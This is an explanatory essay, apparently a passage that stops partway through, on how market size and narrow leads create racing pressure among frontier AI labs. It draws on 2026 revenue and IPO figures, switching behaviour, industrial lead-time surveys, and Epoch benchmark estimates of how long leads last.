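# How market value and short leads create racing pressure among AI labs

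## Market value, lead time and racing pressure: the basic ideas

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading examples. Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models) compete with them, as do several Chinese companies, including Moonshot. The market they compete for is very large, and the best labs are often only weeks or months apart. One explanation for the speed of AI development is that a large market and a small gap together make labs hurry more than the sum of their separate effects. If so, a growing market without a serious rival, or a close rival without much to win, would do little to hurry a lab.

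Frontier labs mostly sell access to their models. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earns its revenue mainly from subscriptions and usage charges. Usage charges bring in the larger part. The company calls this "pay-for-intelligence" in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Many of its customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, so a rival with a better model can quickly take business away.

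There are signs that a lead in model quality affects a lab's revenue. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the expense-management company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then fell from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the fall largely to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's, though he also mentions other possible causes, such as a seasonal dip in use. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because existing customers switching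 to the newest Claude would produce the same figure.

A lead also helps a lab raise money. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's for the first time. The company plans to put its revenue back into research, talent and computing, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), so the money one model earns helps to pay for the next. It is harder to document whether researchers also move to whichever lab is ahead. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its business risks, but most companies would list the same risk.

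### Prize, gap and racing pressure

The prize is the extra value a lab gains by finishing first instead of second or third. It can be much smaller than the market. Anthropic's prospectus puts the economic value of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025, but if five labs would split the resulting business evenly whoever came first, the prize would be close to zero. Vercel, a platform through which software developers send requests to many different models, offers a small example of how much more a leader can earn. In August 2026, open models, which anyone can download and modify, handled more than half of the text on the platform. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending, TechCentral.ie reports.

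The gap is one lab's lead over another at a given moment, usually stated in months. Racing pressure is a lab's private gain from moving slightly faster, given what its rivals do. When one lab is two years ahead, neither gains much by saving a month, because the leader will probably finish first anyway and a month won't let the other catch up. When they are a few weeks apart, both labs know that a month can decide which finishes first.

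A large prize and a narrow gap between labs might create more racing pressure together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that working a month faster raises a lab's chance of winning by 1 percentage point when the gap is wide and by 5 points when it is narrow. The value of that month is the added chance multiplied by the prize.

| | Wide gap (1 point) | Narrow gap (5 points) |
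|---|---|---|
| Prize of $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Prize of $100 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |

Starting from the small prize and the wide gap, enlarging the prize alone adds $0.9 billion to the value of the month, and narrowing the gap alone adds $0.4 billion. Making both changes adds $4.9 billion, more than the $1.3 billion sum of the separate increases. This is an interaction effect, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

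The multiplication depends on the assumption that a month of speed noticeably raises a lab's chance of winning the prize. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for AI labs. In the economist Gan's model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a lab a full year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with one third when all three are level. Gan chose the setting that produces the 55 percent figure so that the labs in the model would race at an assumed speed.

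Rivals are making the same calculation about their own speed. Game theorists analyze such situations using the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which nobody gains by changing only their own. Suppose two labs share the prize equally whenever they go at the same pace, but a lab that hurries while the other goes slowly takes most of it. Both hurrying is then a Nash equilibrium, even though each lab would keep the same share and have more time for testing if both slowed down.

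Anthropic's public position in 2026 resembled the two-lab example. In June it supported a pause in AI development only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, as Fortune (2026) reported. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, the company would adopt most of its proposals for pacing (deliberately developing more slowly than is technically possible so that safety work can catch up) only if the whole industry did. The resemblance is suggestive, but a lab that did not want to slow down could take the same position without giving anything up.

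### Two meanings of a "short lead"

When people say a lab has a short lead, they may mean that its nearest rival is only a month behind, or that rivals will soon copy any advantage it gains. The first meaning concerns the size of the gap, and the second concerns the durability of a lead, which is how long an advantage lasts before rivals match it. The two are easy to confuse, but they can push a lab's incentives in opposite directions, because a small gap makes speed decisive while low durability makes winning worth less.

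OpenAI's o1 is an example of a lead with low durability. It was the company's first "reasoning" model, one that does extra computation before it answers, and OpenAI released it in September 2024 while saying little about how it worked. Competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, and they redirected their efforts towards it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson (2026) use this case in *The AI Race Isn't Real* to argue that moving ahead often helps rivals advance too. They write mainly about the United States and China, but another of their examples involves rival companies. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

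Easy copying tends to narrow gaps and shorten leads at the same time, so it is hard to say how a closer race affects racing pressure. In the table above, suppose that copying brings the labs closer together, so that a month adds 5 points to the chance of winning instead of 1, but also cuts the prize from $100 billion to $10 billion. The value of the month then falls from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, and the labs have less reason to hurry even though the race is closer. If the prize fell only to $50 billion, the value of the month would rise to $2.5 billion.

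The prize may have been shrinking in a similar way in July 2026, when Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot all released cheaper competing models within eight days. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* took the releases as a sign that frontier models were becoming a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly on price.

Low durability could plausibly make labs hurry more. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that labs earn back the cost of a model in the few months after its release, before competitors arrive and margins shrink, so every week of delay hurts. Ball was objecting to government limits on who could use new models, but his reasoning applies to any delay.

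Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and earns an extra $1 billion for each week it stays ahead, until rivals match it on a fixed date. A one-week delay cuts the lab's profit from $2 billion to $1 billion if that date is twelve weeks away, and from $40 billion to $39 billion if it is fifty weeks away. The delay costs $1 billion in both cases, so a shorter window doesn't increase the financial gain from speed. It does leave the lab much closer to a loss, which could reasonably concern a lab with large debts or fixed computing contracts. Overtaking a rival is worth far less when the lead would last twelve weeks than when it would last fifty.

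Durability also depends on what a lab does with its lead. A technical advantage that lasts four months could still win customers who stay for years, if changing supplier is troublesome enough. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, thinks Anthropic has to win business customers quickly and then embed itself so deeply in their work that switching becomes almost impossible. If a lab can do that, even a brief lead is very valuable. The evidence is mixed. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) judged that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting and that the market was unlikely to be winner-take-all (one in which a slightly better product earns most of the revenue), though it said momentum matters at the margins.

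Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, would change this picture most. The first lab to achieve it might pull further ahead every month, making a lead of a few weeks permanent. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because they expect diminishing returns and expect hardware and electricity to hold the leader back while others catch up. But a lab acts on how long it expects a lead to last, even if it is wrong. In its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic treats automating its own research as the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A lab that believes this has a strong reason to hurry, even though rivals have so far copied every product within months.

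### Racing and fast progress

Progress in AI could be very fast without any racing. Cheaper computing and better ideas would speed up even a lab with no competitors. AI systems are also taking over part of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The company warned investors that this could make progress outpace its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, a danger that would exist even without rivals.

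Gan's model illustrates how much growth in computing power alone can speed up AI progress. It covers the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the lab decides. A lab that puts half of its computing power into making models more capable gets through this period in 18 months. A lab that puts in only a quarter takes about 22 months, because it reaches each later stage with more computing power. These numbers come from a scenario, but they show why a quick succession of new models is poor evidence of racing.

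A better test is to ask what a lab would do if its rivals disappeared, or if they all slowed down on the same terms. Any speed it would then give up is due to racing. In practice the causes are hard to separate, because labs buy much of their computing power to keep up with each other. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers since late 2025, and some of that is surely a response to competition. Growth in computing that looks like a background condition in a model may therefore partly result from racing.

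Racing pressure is also different from carelessness. A lab can respond to it by hiring more researchers or buying more chips, without changing its safety tests. Most people who worry about a race have in mind the outcome described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), where competitors are under intense pressure to put speed ahead of safety testing. Whether a lab cuts safety work depends on how much time that work takes and on who suffers the damage if something goes wrong.

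### Rival accounts

One alternative to the central claim is that a large prize mostly attracts new labs and does little to hurry existing ones. Economists have long associated winner-take-all markets with too many entrants, and each new entrant lowers an existing lab's chance of winning, which could make that lab's effort less worthwhile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites earlier work finding an inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation, in which some competition encourages firms to innovate but too much discourages them.

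Models of AI labs don't settle whether adding labs increases racing pressure. UChicago Harris (2026) introduced a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms race towards artificial general intelligence. Gan reports that, in this model, spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts those resources towards speed. In Gan's own model, the effect of adding labs depends on how risk grows with their number. If the total danger from labs working at a given pace stays the same however many there are, each extra lab makes the others work harder. If every lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, competitive pressure peaks at three labs and then declines.

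The other competing account is that fear of a shared disaster may restrain everyone. A lab that ignores the risk its speed imposes on others, which economists would call a hazard externality, will go too fast. But a catastrophe would also destroy the lab's own profits, and if the danger is large enough, that may be reason enough to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose profits rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's, and which both lose everything if disaster strikes. In their model, only racing is stable when the danger of running ahead of safety research is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

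In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, two firms that are exactly level can both stop and wait for safety research to catch up, with no government forcing them to. A small gap between firms therefore need not lead to a fast race, provided that each firm can see what the other is doing. If firms can hide their progress for a while, one can build up a lead before its rival has time to respond, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

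## How much the leading lab stands to gain

The largest estimates of AI's value usually cover the whole economy, and the labs would receive only part of that value. According to The Tribune, Anthropic cites a forecast in its prospectus from the research firm International Data Corporation that investment in AI could have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business captured about 2.2 percent of the total benefit from their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to customers.

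Even the share of AI's market value that goes to labs is larger than what a lab gains by finishing first, because some of that share would go to any lab with a good enough model.

### Revenue, valuations and spending commitments

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. These figures come from the amended prospectus it filed in early November, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

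OpenAI's latest figure comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report, carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). They said the company ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier. Annualized revenue is an estimate of a year's sales at the current rate. Anthropic put its own at $65 billion at the end of July. Anthropic is ahead, but the size of its lead is unclear because the two labs calculate annualized revenue differently. Investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI overestimated its revenue by $20 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026).

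Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest ever. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. Hindustan Times reports that the shares were 45 percent above the offer price by December 3, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion.

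The difference of almost $1 trillion is not a reliable measure of what a lab gains by being ahead, because OpenAI also loses far more money than Anthropic and both valuations include guesses about which lab will lead in future. Those guesses vary widely. Business Today reports that in October the research firm New Constructs estimated Anthropic was worth $150 billion, less than a tenth of its stock market value a few weeks later.

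Both labs have promised to spend much more than they earn. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing. The lower figure of $417 billion in the previous section leaves out contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned. OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade.

The large technology companies are spending on a similar scale. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Later that month, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by these four companies and Oracle, though some of that spending is unrelated to AI.

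This spending is better evidence that the market is large than that the leading lab stands to gain a lot, because several of these companies also rent computing to the labs. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to the report Mowshowitz quotes. Google builds competing models but also owns shares in Anthropic, so it would recover some of its lost profit if Anthropic finished ahead of it.

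### What customers pay for a better model

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text such as a word or part of one. According to TechCentral.ie, the investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell 97 percent, from $17 to 50 cents, between the end of 2024 and October 2026. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80 percent in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September.

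Morningstar's figure is for a fixed level of performance, so it mainly shows how fast an older model loses its value. Customers still pay a lot for newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic processed 30 percent of the tokens on Vercel's platform and received 65.1 percent of the spending, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026), so its customers paid on average more than four times as much per token as other labs' customers. Open models processed most of the platform's tokens in August but received only 14 percent of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

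Falling prices haven't yet removed this premium. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, tracked American businesses' AI spending with Ramp's payment data. The average price per token fell by 21 percent in a month, but the share of spending on OpenAI's and Anthropic's most capable models rose in October from 67.7 to 69.5 percent.

These figures suggest a large reward for being near the front. They are much weaker evidence of a reward for being first, because two labs share the premium. A more direct test came in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later at the same price. In the first 12 days after Astra's release, Astra received 7.7 percent of all spending on Vercel and Fable 5.1 received 3.7 percent, TechCentral.ie reports. Astra earned about twice as much as Fable 5.1, but the two together made up only about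 a ninth of spending.

Many customers don't want the most powerful model. Between July and August, Claude Fable 5's share of Vercel spending fell from 13.2 to 4.9 percent, as nine in ten of the teams using it cut back. Their most common replacement was Claude Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token. Anthropic kept much of the business because it also had a good cheaper model.

### How customers respond when a rival improves

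How much the leading lab gains also depends on switching costs, the money and trouble involved in changing supplier. When these are low, a lab with a better model can win customers quickly, but it can also lose them to the next lab that releases a better one.

OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 25 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 32 percent, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). The article attributes the shift to two Claude models popular with programmers, but it doesn't give a source for the figures.

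More recent shifts took weeks. OpenRouter, like Vercel, lets developers choose among many companies' models. OpenAI's share of the combined business spending there on OpenAI and Anthropic models rose from about 20 percent in January 2026 to nearly 60 percent in the weeks after GPT-6 came out in September. It then fell back to the mid-30s, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), which describes a Wall Street Journal chart. In November, Google's share of the combined spending on Google and Anthropic models rose from about a quarter to more than half within a month, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026). Google had just released several Gemini 4 models, including one priced 25 percent below Claude Opus 5.5, so the lower price may have mattered as much as the quality.

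A lead in usage doesn't always last. xAI's models processed the most tokens on OpenRouter for three months in late 2025 and then dropped out of the top five, according to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026). DeepSeek rose from seventh place in March 2026 to first in June after releasing a new model.

However, OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, and many large companies buy directly from the labs. Zonebourse also cites an estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic still receives 55 percent of what large companies spend on direct access to models, compared with 9 percent for Google. OpenAI's total revenue moved less than its OpenRouter share. Its sales surged after GPT-6 and stayed flat after its successor, GPT-6.2, which customers liked less.

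One reason may be that many companies buy from several labs at once. Kharazian reports that in October 2026, 44.8 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 56.8 percent paid for AI of any kind. At least 28.6 percent, or about half of those buying AI, must therefore have paid both. These companies can move work to a better model without signing up with a new supplier. They can also keep paying the lab that has fallen behind, which leaves it with some income and a chance to win the work back.

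Both labs were also gaining customers. In April 2026, Anthropic had 34.4 percent of the businesses in the same data and OpenAI had 32.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026). By October each had gained at least 8 percentage points, although the lab with the best model had changed several times. In a fast-growing market, a lab that falls behind may grow more slowly without losing existing customers.

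The same growth makes customer loyalty hard to measure. Anthropic reports that for every $100 its customers spent a year earlier, those same customers now spend about $900, even after accounting for those who left or cut back, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). This could simply mean that companies are using much more AI, though in a mature industry it would indicate remarkable loyalty.

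### Lead time as a way to profit from an invention

Schumpeterian rent is the extra profit an innovator earns before others copy the innovation. A company can protect this profit with patents or secrecy, or rely on lead time, selling the new product while competitors are still catching up.

In the Yale survey, reported in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick, Nelson and colleagues asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of American business to rate how well six methods protected the competitive advantage from a new product or production process, on a scale from 1 to 7. For new products, lead time scored 5.4 on average and patents used to prevent copying scored 4.3. For new processes, the scores were 5.1 and 3.5. Sales and service efforts scored slightly higher than lead time for products, at 5.6.

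*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) analyzed a 1994 Carnegie Mellon University survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. Managers answered a more concrete question by estimating the percentage of their own recent innovations for which each method had been effective.

| Average share of innovations protected | Products | Processes |
|---|---|---|
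| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Lead time ranked above patents in both surveys, even though the questions differed. This makes it plausible that AI labs also depend on being early. But the surveys covered manufacturers, whose products usually take more time and equipment to copy than software does. A new AI model might therefore be protected for only a few months, rather than the years a lead can protect a new machine. The surveys also didn't measure how many months of lead a company needed.

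Secrecy scored high in the Carnegie Mellon survey, especially for processes, and a lab's training methods are a kind of process. OpenAI's o1 shows a limit to this protection, because competitors learned from the release itself which approach to try. The high score for sales and service in the Yale survey may be more relevant to labs today. Financial Express reports that more than half of Anthropic's customers who spent at least $100,000 in a year used both its developer platform and one of its applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 30 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Replacing both would take more work than replacing a model alone.

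### User data and computing power

A lead could also grow by itself, because a lab with more customers sees more examples of how people use its models, which can help it improve the next one. The Tribune notes that Anthropic's strategy includes improving its models through customer feedback.

*The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines when this advantage would last. In its model, a lab's stock of useful data changes from one period to the next according to

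d(next) = (1 − δ) × d(now) + λ × M,

where M is the amount of work the lab does for customers, λ is how much data each unit of work produces, and δ is the share of old data that loses its usefulness. More customers always mean more data. But the data creates a lasting advantage only if it helps the lab with tasks that its models can't yet do reliably. Otherwise, having more customers mainly moves profit from one lab to another.

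The paper distinguishes tasks by how many dependent steps they involve and how easily someone can catch and correct mistakes. Programming can take many steps, but it is forgiving, because a program can test its output and try again. A single mistake in driving may be irreversible, even when the actions involved are simple. User data is most informative for forgiving tasks, where failures are visible and someone corrects them. Cheaper rivals also catch up fastest on these tasks, because they can make up for a weaker model with repeated attempts.

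Programming is probably the most important case commercially, because engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October 2026. User data should help the leader a lot in this market, but followers should also find it easiest to catch up there. The model doesn't show which effect is stronger in practice, because the paper doesn't fit it to market data.

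Money can create a similar loop, because revenue and investment from one model help pay for the computing power behind the next. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, about twice its revenue. A year later it spent $8.95 billion, but that was only 55 percent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express.

Investors still provided most of the money available for future spending. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. OpenAI held more than $130 billion three months later, so by then Anthropic's lead in revenue had not given it an obvious advantage in cash.

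That changed in the autumn. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic raised another $81 billion in November, while OpenAI cut its latest funding round by $10 billion and lowered its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's revenue had just disappointed investors. This is what you would expect from the loop, but one season of fundraising can't show how strong the loop is, and investors were also growing more nervous about AI in general.

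The loop is also slow because labs have to book much of their computing power years in advance, so a lab can't quickly turn a lead of a few weeks into a larger data center. A lab benefits more if investors expect it to stay ahead and fund the capacity early.

Some competitors don't need the loop, because they can afford to train their next model without first selling the best one. Google can pay for AI with its advertising profits, and it designs its own chips. SpaceX has what Kharazian calls an immense advantage in computing power, although only 6.3 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for its AI products in October, up 2.2 percentage points from the month before.

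### Could one lab take most of the market?

Markets that end up with one dominant company often have network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products have few network effects. A company that uses Claude to write software gains little when other companies use it too. They also point out that people choose models for their cost, speed, style and reliability, so the most capable model won't suit everyone.

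Anthropic's prospectus supports both sides. The company says its success depends "in large part" on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). It also warns that the differences between advanced models may narrow, TechCentral.ie reports. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither statement is a forecast. But a company that expected an unbeatable lead would have little reason to worry about its product becoming interchangeable with rivals' products.

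Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to expect something more extreme. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, partly because of evidence that returns so far are closer to logarithmic than exponential, meaning that each tenfold increase in resources yields roughly the same amount of progress.

That evidence comes mostly from scaling up models that people designed, and an AI that found better research methods might not follow the same pattern. The winner-take-all argument therefore depends heavily on a technology whose returns nobody has fully observed yet.

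How much the leading lab gains may also vary by use. *The Task Frontier Race* predicts that a single lab is most likely to dominate tasks that are both long and unforgiving, such as drug discovery, where a better model, better tools and better data reinforce each other. It predicts that cheaper rivals will remain useful in programming.

For now, the market seems to have a small leading group rather than a single winner. A few labs collect most of the spending, and the order among them changes often. A lab that dropped out of the group would probably lose a great deal. Finishing second has so far been much less damaging. OpenAI kept about $50 billion in annualized revenue through a weak autumn.

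A lab may still hurry to win existing business, even if its new model is only slightly better. *The Task Frontier Race* makes this point formally. When customers switch easily, the revenue a lab gains can be much larger than the benefit to society. Suppose customers who spend $20 billion a year would all move to a model that is worth just $1 billion a year more to them. The winning lab would gain up to $20 billion in annual revenue from an improvement that created only $1 billion in annual value.

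### Two markets of the same size

Suppose two labs compete in each of two markets, and customers in each market spend $100 billion a year. All the numbers are invented. In the commodity market, the models are nearly interchangeable, so the leader gets slightly more business and neither lab can charge much more than its running costs. In the premium market, most customers want the better model and pay extra for it. Profit here means revenue minus the cost of serving customers, before subtracting fixed costs such as training.

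| | Commodity market | Premium market |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's revenue | $52 billion | $80 billion |
| Follower's revenue | $48 billion | $20 billion |
| Leader's profit margin | 10% | 40% |
| Follower's profit margin | 10% | 10% |
| Leader's profit | $5.2 billion | $32 billion |
| Follower's profit | $4.8 billion | $2 billion |
| **Prize for a year in first place** | **$0.4 billion** | **$30 billion** |

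The prize is 75 times larger in the premium market, so the commodity market would have to grow to $7.5 trillion a year to match it. If working a month faster raised a lab's chance of finishing first by 5 percentage points, as in the earlier narrow-gap example, that month would be worth $1.5 billion in the premium market and $20 million in the commodity market.

Suppose each lab also pays $10 billion a year for training and computing contracts. In the premium market, the leader makes $22 billion and the follower loses $8 billion. In the commodity market, both labs lose about $5 billion. The prizes stay at $30 billion and $0.4 billion because the leader and the follower pay the same fixed cost.

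Labs in the commodity market could still have more to gain from leading if heavy losses forced one of them to close. The survivor could then raise its prices and keep all the customers, so a small advantage in revenue might decide which lab gets the whole market.

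## How long leads last

A lab profits from a lead only while it lasts, but labs don't publish how far ahead they are. Outsiders have to estimate leads from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing AI models. No single benchmark works for long, because once every good model scores close to 100 percent, the results no longer show who is ahead. A very hard benchmark has the same problem while every model scores close to zero.

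The research organization Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models from different labs and years on one scale.

### Turning benchmark scores into months

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the index. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

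score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Suppose α is 1 and two models have capabilities 4 and 5 units above the difficulty of an easy benchmark. They score 98.2 and 99.3 percent, so they look almost the same. On a harder benchmark whose difficulty is halfway between their capabilities, they score 38 and 62 percent.

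A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The paper's version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

The formula depends only on differences between C and D, so the zero point and the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

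Converting points into months requires a rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. That is 1.17 points a month, or one point about every 26 days.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, scored 157.33 when it came out on July 16, 2026, while the leading model, Claude Fable 5, had 162.48. Dividing the 5.15-point gap by 1.17 points a month gives a lag of 4.4 months. The lag can also be measured from the date a model first beat Kimi K3's score. GPT-5.4 Pro did so on March 5, 133 days before Kimi K3 came out, which also gives 4.4 months. The two methods often agree less closely, because the best score rises in jumps.

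The table applies the first method to each lab's best model in the data Epoch downloaded on September 1, 2026.

| Lab | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
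| SpaceX | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Google's row probably makes it look weaker than it was, because Flash models are its smaller and cheaper line.

The three-week gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too short for the index to measure. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or nearly three months of progress on either side of the estimate, and the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro covers almost the same range. The data show that both labs were ahead of Meta, but not which of the two was first. A lead of half a year for either looks unlikely.

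The number of months also depends on how fast the whole field is moving, so a follower can get closer in time without getting closer in capability. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, and at that rate Kimi K3's gap would have been ten months. Progress may since have sped up again. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page gives a best score of 173, compared with 153 for Gemini 3 Pro, which led in November 2025. That is a rise of 20 points in roughly a year, and at that rate Kimi K3's gap would be three months.

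### Time in first place

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place on the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at 98 days. Seventeen models took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median stay was about seven weeks.

These figures count models, so a lab appears to lose its lead when it improves on its own best model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed 17 times. In Epoch's September data, only nine of those changes moved first place to a different lab, and in the other eight a new OpenAI model replaced an older one.

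Adding up the days by lab gives a different picture. The table covers March 14, 2023 to September 1, 2026.

| Lab | Days in first place | Share of the period | Longest unbroken run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,020 | 81% | 352 days |
| Anthropic | 208 | 16% | 84 days |
| Google | 39 | 3% | 23 days |

GPT-4 accounts for only part of OpenAI's total. Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI led for three stretches of 200, 216 and 180 days, separated by Google leads of 16 and 23 days. For most of that period, the leading lab stayed ahead for about half a year at a time, even though individual models led for only weeks.

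A lab can stay in first place for a long time with only a small lead. In July 2025, in the middle of OpenAI's 216-day run, xAI released Grok 4, which scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's best model, a gap of about two weeks of progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks later and extended its lead to 3 points. It had surely been working on GPT-5 for much longer than that, so the timing isn't evidence that Grok 4 made it hurry. But without a new model, OpenAI would probably have lost first place before long.

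Some of the changes at the top are also doubtful. Epoch counts any increase in the best score, however small, and recalculates old scores when it adds new data. One version of the index put GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, and a later version put it 0.8 points behind. Anthropic's 84-day lead, which had not ended by September 1, depends on the later version.

A lab can also lead the market without leading the index. OpenAI had led the index for four months when Anthropic overtook it in business customers. One possible reason is that a single score doesn't show what each model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Programming accounts for a large share of business spending on AI, so a lab that is second overall could still lead in business sales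 if its models are better at programming.

### Open and Chinese models

Labs further behind may have little chance of finishing first, but they limit how long the leader can charge a high price. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the gap between open-weight and closed models overlaps with the gap between China and the United States.

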